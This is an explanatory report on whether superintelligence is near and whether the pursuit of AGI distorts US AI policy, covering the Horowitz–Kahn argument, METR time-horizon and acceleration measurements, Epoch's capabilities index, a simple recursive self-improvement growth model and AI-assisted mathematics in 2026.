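# Is superintelligence near, and does the pursuit of AGI distort US AI policy and adoption?

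## What is the argument about AGI and American AI policy?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all trying to build such systems, and American politicians of both parties now say the United States must build them before China does.

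In 2025 a group of American analysts argued that superintelligence is not close, and that the US government, by racing towards it, neglects the practical use of the AI it already has. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made this case in "The Cost of the AGI Delusion", which Foreign Affairs published on 26 September 2025. The dispute that followed involves three questions: how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether pursuing it takes anything away from the use of existing AI, and what a government should fund while nobody knows the date. People often answer one of these as though it settled the others.

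Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, and the work of building them. Adoption, or diffusion, is the spread of existing AI into the work of firms, agencies and households. A timeline, in this literature, is a probability distribution over the date when a defined capability arrives, so the single year quoted as someone's "AGI timeline" is usually the middle of a wide range. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Lindsay (2025) thinks little of this idea but explains it fairly in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. He notes that Anthropic's developers already use its model Claude to help write software for new versions of Claude, and that if humans could leave that loop entirely ("a big if!"), improvement might in theory outrun human understanding.

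### Why "how soon" has no single answer

OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the last days of 2025, technology commentators on X declared that AGI had arrived. According to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026), they meant programs that match or exceed people at most economically valuable tasks. Their evidence was a series of updates to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had begun to finish complex programming jobs with far less supervision. They saw the updates as an advance in a general system that could do almost any work done at a computer. Their definition is close to OpenAI's but sets a lower bar, because the programs need only match people, at tasks rather than whole jobs, and don't have to be highly autonomous.

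Stricter definitions of AGI put its arrival later. Henry and Shattuck (2025), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, a report on a University of Pennsylvania conference, require a model at least equal to human experts across a broad range of tasks that can also improve itself. Horowitz and Kahn require a system that can match or exceed human cognition, including the ability to learn new things, and a system that programs very well could fail that test. Lindsay has the strictest definition, a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, and he puts the chance of seeing one in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He published that estimate in late November 2025, about a month before the commentators on X announced that AGI was here. Much of the disagreement is about the definition of AGI, but part of it is about what machines can do,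 since Lindsay believes that judgement, with the goals and values that guide it, remains a human function.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's website, treats "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as names for the same thing, an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. Horowitz and Kahn also switch between the terms when they define AGI as matching or exceeding human cognition and then deny that *superintelligence* is imminent. A reader could accept that denial and still think AGI in OpenAI's sense is a year or two away.

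Agreeing on a definition would not produce a single date either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that demonstrating a capability, deploying it and transforming society may each happen on a different timeline. Two analysts could also agree that superintelligence is unlikely to be imminent, yet have reason to spend public money quite differently because one gives it a one-in-five chance by 2030 and the other one in fifty.

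Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent critics of AI hype, argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, because AI's meaningful effects will depend on long-term diffusion rather than sudden breakthroughs (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). If they are right, knowing when AGI will arrive would not help a government much in deciding what to do.

### The five premises

Horowitz directs Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, and Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They had rehearsed part of the case three months earlier, when Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, objected that nuclear comparisons inflate expectations and distract from practical rules for particular sectors. Their target in Foreign Affairs is a specific picture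 of the future. In it, an AGI improves itself, quickly surpasses people, and hands the first country to build it economic and military advantages so large that no rival can catch up. Against that picture their argument comes to five premises:

1. Superintelligence is unlikely to be imminent.
2. The value of AI comes through adoption.
3. Competition with China over AI is a long contest without a finish line.
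4. Pursuing AGI comes at the expense of adoption.
5. Given all that, policy should put adoption first.

Horowitz and Kahn defend the first premise mostly by pointing to the models of 2025. They list lasting weaknesses, such as shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory, and describe GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, as a normal advance. They also observe that enthusiasts had cooled. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared his company's research to the Manhattan Project in July and called AGI "not a useful concept" in August. Such evidence goes out of date quickly. One underwhelming release is a poor guide to the release after next, and a chief executive's change of tone is a worse one. The premise is modest, since "unlikely" allows a sizeable chance. But they make a bolder claim a few lines later, where they expect progress to stay iterative "for now, and possibly forever",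 and the models of 2025 cannot support "possibly forever".

They support the second premise with examples from history. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes didn't get power outlets until many years later. The modern combustion engine dates from 1876, decades before cars became common. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, whose value comes from many uses across the economy, and people take a long time to work out those uses.

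The same histories support the third premise. No inventor or country kept electricity to itself. A German invented the engine, but Ford, an American company, took the early lead in cars through better production. Horowitz and Kahn add that AI researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as finishing the supposed race. That is a fair objection to any policy whose stated aim is "reaching AGI", but it doesn't rule out a level of capability past which a lead becomes hard to close. The historical analogy has a similar gap, because neither electricity nor the combustion engine did research on its own successor. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement will say that the analogy therefore fails on the point in dispute. Horowitz and Kahn describe that expectation accurately, and answer it with the analogy and the flaws of 2025's models.

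The fourth premise is about crowding out, which happens when one use of money, power, people or attention leaves less for another than there would otherwise have been. The article has the least evidence for this premise. Horowitz and Kahn show that Washington had become interested in AGI. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in September 2024 that it was "here and now"; Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill in July 2025 to give the Pentagon an AGI steering committee; and a congressional commission wanted a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But this interest doesn't show that anything else lost out, and they name no budget, office or team that shrank because of AGI. They blame the lag in federal computer systems on decades of siloing and bureaucratic process, which began long before Congress took an interest in AGI. They conclude that Washington "must ensure" that the pursuit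 of AGI does not come at adoption's expense. That reads as a warning about what could happen, and showing that it already has would take different evidence.

The fifth premise sets out policies based on the other four. Horowitz and Kahn want a large AI literacy initiative for public employees of every kind, including training in automation bias (the tendency to overestimate a system's accuracy). They want agencies to accept offers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then letting the government use their models for almost nothing. They also want Washington to modernise its computing and its data, which sit in unconnected systems, and they expect procurement to cost billions of dollars over a few years, especially at the Pentagon. Finally, they want the administration to carry out its plan to expand the National AI Research Resource, a young federal scheme that gives researchers, educators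 and students the tools for advanced AI work, because universities can make breakthroughs in safety and efficiency but lack the capacities of a big firm.

The programme also has an economic rationale. Many corporate AI pilots never reach regular use, and Horowitz and Kahn think a government that visibly makes AI work in a large, awkward bureaucracy would make AI seem less risky to private firms and create demand for tools that are useful now.

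In a short but important concession, they write that none of this means officials should stop thinking about AGI. Some of the best policies for the present, they add, would also bring more advanced systems sooner, including the research spending in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act and continued investment in the power grid. Horowitz had acted on the same view. In the month the article appeared, he was a series editor for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned on the strategic consequences of AGI. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) summarised the demand as investing in adoption "just as much, if not more than, in AGI", which is much milder than the word "delusion". The concession also slightly weakens the fourth premise, because to the extent that chips and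 electricity serve both adoption and AGI, spending on one does not take money from the other.

### How far the critics go

O'Shaughnessy (2023) raised the same worry at the Carnegie Endowment two years before Horowitz and Kahn, in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. In March 2025, Salvaggio (2025) asked in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* why policymakers behaved as if it were. By that autumn, writers on the subject differed in how much they claimed about AGI itself.

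The mildest version of the argument still treats AGI as a serious goal. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND count five AI races, of which AGI is one. Geopolitics of AGI's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* sets out a version of their argument in which the United States may hold a narrow lead in the race for AGI, but its position in the other four is "far more precarious".

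In August 2025, Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that the United States should stop obsessing over AGI. Schmidt, who ran Google and later chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, was an unexpected person to argue this. Horowitz and Kahn recall that at the start of that summer he was still saying AI was underhyped. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* presents the article as one of several signs that an earlier American consensus on AI was breaking down.

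RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) came out four days after the Foreign Affairs article and goes further by rejecting the idea that the contest is a sprint. It says national security circles picture a clear finish line that some country will cross in the next few years. It considers an "AI diffusion marathon" a better description and is mostly about a national strategy for running one. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* made the same argument in January 2026 and added that using AI at scale requires public trust. Participants at Perry World House's October 2025 conference agreed that "the AGI race" had no clear timeline, measure or theory of victory, and that diffusion should come first. Horowitz directs Perry World House, so their agreement is not fully independent support.

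The most extreme critics call AGI a myth. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, traces the fear of AGI to three connected fallacies. He claims that *The Myth of AGI* offers the first systematic evaluation of the assumptions behind that fear, and a 2025 journal article with a nearly identical title makes the same argument. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise that AGI is just over the horizon is "tilting the scales" in debates about AI's current effects on society. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender are harsher still. In Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, they describe claims of AGI as cover for abandoning the social contract, because believers are ready to drop every other scientific and social aim for this one.

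Several of these critics also ask who gains from the story of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens its account of the industry's campaign with Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Wang took a full page in the Washington Post to tell him that America "must win the AI war". Lindsay adds that defence contractors profit too. These interests are a good reason to discount what the people who hold them say about when AGI will arrive, but they are not evidence that the predicted dates are wrong. The same concern applies to the case for adoption, because the companies that talk up AGI would also sell the government most of the AI that an adoption drive would buy.

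The critics agree less than their titles suggest, and they differ over the remedy. Horowitz and Kahn want officials to use more AI, and sooner. AI Now wants people to contest the whole direction of the technology. Lindsay accepts an important role for AI in national security, but the dangers he lists include officers who depend on it too much and money that goes to AI instead of people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the argument that is hardest to square with the premise that AGI talk crowds out adoption, because in his account it sped adoption up. He contends in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that predictions of imminent AGI made the White House think language models vital to national survival, and so helped push governments into using unreliable systems in war. He offers this as a "perhaps", with little evidence beyond the sequence of events, but the mechanism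 is at least as plausible as the one Horowitz and Kahn propose.

### Which premises can fail

Even if the first premise is wrong and superintelligence is three years away, adoption may still deserve more money. An agency whose staff cannot use today's models, and whose records are in systems that no model can access, will be no better able to use a stronger one. Kahl and Mitre reach much the same conclusion without doubting AGI, by pointing to the other races that the country could lose. A short timeline does change which kinds of adoption are worth funding. Training and data work that produce results within a year or two keep their value, but a procurement reform that matures in the late 2030s looks like a poor use of the time left. A near date would overturn the argument only if the first country to reach superintelligence also gains a lead its rivals cannot close, and extra government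 effort makes a real difference to which country gets there first.

Even if the first premise is true and superintelligence is decades away, it doesn't follow that the government should pay for adoption, since firms have their own reasons to buy tools that work. Horowitz and Kahn need a further premise, such as their point about lowering the perceived risk for private firms. Timing does matter to policy. An article in Lawfare argues that a delay in superintelligence changes what a government ought to do, even if it eventually arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that in a long stagnation, questions about AGI dates would matter less and the economics of how technologies spread would become more relevant.

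If the pursuit of AGI is not crowding out adoption, it does not have the "cost" claimed in the article's title, and the United States could do both. The shortfall in adoption might still be real. Henry and Shattuck report "systemic underinvestment in diffusion" in the United States, above all in government operations and critical services, alongside unmatched spending at the frontier. But they also say that private labs, chipmakers, utilities and cloud companies are the ones investing in AI infrastructure. The federal training budget does not shrink when one of them builds a data centre. The two aims could compete only for electricity, chips, skilled people or the attention of officials. Some obstacles affect both aims. New York State's year-long moratorium on very large new data centres, which Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* reported in the summer of 2026, restricted buildings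 that companies use both to train frontier models and to run the ones that people already use.

The conclusion depends most on the second premise, that the value of AI comes through adoption. If a laboratory could turn one system directly into a decisive cyberweapon or a decade's worth of scientific results, without hospitals, factories or tax offices adopting it, broad adoption would matter much less in the contest with China. This would be true whether the system arrived in 2028 or 2045.

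## Why do some researchers expect superintelligence within a few years?

Researchers who expect superintelligence within a few years pay more attention to how fast AI models improve than to what the models of 2025 did badly, which was Horowitz and Kahn's main focus. They argue that several measures of AI ability have risen quickly for years and will soon pass the level of human experts if the rise continues. They also argue that recursive self-improvement has partly begun and could speed up the rise. The first claim doesn't depend on the second, and until November 2026 the public evidence for recursive self-improvement came almost entirely from AI companies themselves.

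### Time horizons

The best-known trend is in models' time horizons, measured by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the abilities of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test gives a long trend line, because models soon master almost any fixed test and scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old scores. METR avoided this problem by timing human experts on tasks of very different lengths. The original set ranged from 66 small software steps, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, to research problems that take an expert eight hours. METR could therefore plot GPT-2, which could barely finish a coherent paragraph,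 on the same chart as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can write a complex program in one go.

METR first estimated that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew roughly 3.3 times a year. In January 2026 it published a revision, Time Horizon 1.1, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. The revised doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the new pace at ten times a year, which lies between those two fits. A model with a 16-hour horizon needs a 125-fold increase to reach 2,000 hours, or one working year. That takes about 25 months at ten times a year and about four years at the older pace.

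The same post predicts that the pace will drop again. It links the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their compute (the chips and processing time that AI needs), but not once it takes up a sizeable share.

A model with a 16-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs, so the figure does not mean that the model can work unattended for two days on whatever an employer gives it. Horizons are also much shorter at higher success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic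 released in February 2026, METR's figures were about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon for both models, so reliability at least did not fall further behind, although two models are limited evidence.

Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that people were citing METR's work as proof of AGI within five years, when it had little to do with AGI and even counted against the most aggressive forecasts. The claim about aggressive forecasts no longer holds up well because it predates the shorter doubling times, but METR's work still has little to do with AGI.

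METR has since run short of tasks that are hard enough. In May 2026, its tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure longer time horizons. This measure therefore cannot show whether the models of late 2026 stayed on the trend.

### The capabilities index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The units have no natural meaning, so the useful figure is how much the top score rises in a year.

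*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. Epoch's researchers fitted several curves to the history of each measure, such as a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and compared how well each curve predicted data they had held back. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This finding supports the first claim more than the second, because a new training method can speed up progress without making the next one easier to find.

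Epoch's scores for released models have since risen at about the same rate. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 or 15 that Epoch gives as the trend since 2024. Judging by these models alone, progress has been fast and steady, with no take-off.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford objects that the companies have stronger, unreleased models, and that the acceleration is visible only when those models are counted. The blogger thezvi quotes him and agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that a claim of steady progress was defensible based on public models alone. METR's work inside Anthropic matters in large part because outsiders cannot normally test whether Wildeford is right.

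### Research mathematics in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, it implies a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution.

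Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small piece of Lean called the kernel tests every inference against fundamental axioms. Unlike a language model, the kernel follows fixed rules and rejects any gap, so using it to check a computer's work isn't circular. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

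Early reports, such as *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), treated the announcement as an unverified claim. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Lean's library of formal mathematics, issued a joint statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The statement had to be checked too, because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would matter much less. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard had raised that possibility on the first day, when he put the chance that the proof was right at 98 to 99%. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted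 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's own wording of the hypothesis.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the checks finished by 22 November, including one of all 175,187 modules by a separately written checker, had found no errors, though Lean's standard kernel was still working through the complete exported proof. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the verification himself and also found no errors. Alpöge's library also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, for a family of functions related to Riemann's, but not for wider families.

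The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. It requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, rules that its president, Martin Bridson, says date from "a pre-AI era". The institute is partly waiting for people to understand the proof, which nobody, including Alpöge, fully does yet. It is reasonable to require that understanding for a prize, but the lack of it casts little doubt on whether the theorem is true.

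Much of the year's other AI mathematics is less well verified. OpenAI claimed a breakthrough in September on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and on 6 October it announced a proof of the "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved since September, and that mathematicians have thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to check. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the manuscripts it released in October but warned that the others could contain errors, as The Next Web reported that month in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Until someone checks the others, the count of solved problems will include unconfirmed claims.

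The Riemann proof alone refutes the idea that these systems only recombine what people already know how to do. It is less clear how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says that they worked together for about six weeks, that he steered the search towards a promising approach, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Lean can certify the theorem but not his account of who did what, and he works for a company that had gone public the day before his announcement. People may also have been close to a proof without AI. On the day of the announcement, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for nearly 12 years without AI, and his former supervisor Brian Conrad considers it credible.

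Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the results. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich, in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the computer "extraordinarily picky". A model needs a strict checker like this to try an enormous number of ideas and keep the ones that work. Someone trying to improve an AI model has no such checker and has to run experiments, which use expensive chips and may give ambiguous answers.

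### What a feedback loop requires

A small model, of a kind that economists use for research in general, makes the second claim precise. Let A stand for the capability of AI and R for the amount of research effort that goes into improving it. Suppose that

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace, and if λ is 0.5, twice the effort gives only about 1.4 times the pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology improves. While people do all the research, A rises much faster than their number, and β slows progress unless companies keep adding researchers and compute.

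Now suppose that AI does the research, so that effort grows in proportion to A itself. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, the doubling times shrink as a geometric series, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, equal to the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(β−λ). If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI is doing all the work.

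Take a first doubling of 4 months, which is near the recent pace for time horizons (though A in this model is not a time horizon):

| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | All later doublings included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 times as long | 21 months | 25 months |
| 0.1 | 0.93 times as long | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0 | the same | 40 months | no limit |
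| −0.1 | 1.07 times as long | 56 months | no limit |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. A becomes infinite at 25 or 60 months only in the formula. Physical limits would apply well before then, because chips take time to make and experiments take time to run.

The sign of λ − β determines whether progress explodes or slows down, but it matters less over the first ten doublings than people often assume. Changing λ − β from 0.1 to −0.1 lengthens those doublings from 30 months to 56, about the same effect as lengthening the first doubling from 4 months to 7 or 8. Someone can therefore expect superintelligence within a few years without expecting an explosion, as long as they think that the present pace will hold and that a thousandfold gain in whatever A measures would be enough. The second belief is harder to support, because no measure in use shows how large A would have to be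 for superintelligence.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR in July 2026, discuss a fuller model of this kind and ask whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions some such economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. All of these results depend on replacing R with A. If people still have to do some essential part of the work, their speed limits the whole process, so how much of the research AI does today matters a great deal.

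### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on this. The most quoted figure is that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job and a model may write longer code than a person would.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for a researcher's total output. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, output would more than double if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. In a simplified example, suppose that code contributes one third of the value of research and everything else stays the same. Eight times the code then multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. If code contributes only a fifth, the factor drops to about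 1.5. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with him and that Claude, but no other person, checked the mathematics.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Its own models made these ratings, as Anthropic notes, and the company has a commercial interest in a high number. The increase is still more informative than the level, provided that the models' ratings did not become more generous between February and August. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, projects from this trend that Claude will lead most of the research by the middle of 2027, but two measurements six months apart are weak evidence for that projection.

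OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

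Staff surveys are weaker evidence than any of this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated they were around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI. That was double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

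METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May 2026, when it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the underlying staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier METR research showing that people's answers to such surveys are badly calibrated.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

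Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). No outside group had previously had this much access to such data.

METR saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and figures on how efficient the company's algorithms had become. It also saw staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal documents about autonomous research, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance. Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases.

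METR judges overall that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is the judgement of most of the people who worked on the project, not a confidence interval as Thezvi presents it, and they still disagree among themselves.

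A separate statistical estimate uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on that version at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express lists three of them, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report, whose training ended between July and October. The estimate rises each time newer models are added, as one would expect if progress were still accelerating, but the result also depends a good deal on a few recent models that nobody outside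 the company can test.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the plainest reading, 80% of a doubling means that Anthropic would have been improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and that AI raised this to 2 times, an increase by a factor of about 1.7.

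Claude made that contribution mainly as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that people using AI had sped up research more than AI working entirely on its own, although METR saw some signs that this would soon change. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, summarised METR's finding by saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". People are therefore still a large part of R in the growth law.

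Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it acknowledges that the public now has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His argument is plausible, but outsiders can see only a minority of the reasons for the report's conclusion.

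There are some reasons to trust METR anyway. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It also had reasons to expect a different answer. METR considered a marked acceleration surprising in principle, because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

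METR says its estimate may be too high because Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers, because METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and makes a poor baseline. The estimate may be too low because some growth rates had risen again very recently, because automating more of the research could speed up progress further, and because the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' real-world effects. The baseline problem seems the most serious. If the earlier period was slow for reasons specific to Anthropic, part of the apparent acceleration is the company catching up, and the finding would be weaker evidence about AI in general. METR examined only Anthropic, and no outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

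### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, and it found that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

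McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stood against its safety policy. Anthropic addressed the safety policy within days, in documents for its stock market flotation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. An earlier version of the prospectus warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. The 10 November version states that Anthropic has met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. But the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, concludes with some uncertainty that this model does not meet the threshold. Zinner thinks both can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the research is going. Ajeya Cotra of METR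 reads the threshold as already crossed. AI's own contribution is somewhere near 1.7, with a wide margin either side, so the evidence is consistent with either reading.

A doubled pace would be the first good outside evidence that AI substantially speeds up AI development, but it would not show whether λ is larger than β. As AI goes from doing almost none of the research to doing a good part of it, total effort jumps and progress speeds up whichever exponent is larger. If β is larger, the pace falls back only later, once AI does nearly everything and ideas keep getting harder to find, so the two cases could look the same in 2026.

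METR looked for anything already starting to hold AI research back. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR is not confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information came in. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

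## What could keep superintelligence further away?

People who think superintelligence is further away mostly argue that today's models lack abilities that more of the same training won't give them, or that parts of AI research will stay slow however good the models become.

### The weaknesses listed in 2025

Horowitz and Kahn wrote in September 2025 that the best language models still had many of the problems that models had in 2022. They listed shallow reasoning, brittle generalisation (failure on cases unlike the training examples) and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). They also said the models lacked long-term memory, continual learning and genuine metacognition, which is awareness of one's own thinking, such as knowing when one is guessing.

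The complaint about shallow reasoning has held up worst. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch's correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors may have lowered the early scores, but even if the 2025 model had been given credit for every faulty problem, it would have scored far below 97.6%. Given these results and the Riemann proof, "shallow" no longer fairly describes what these models do in mathematics.

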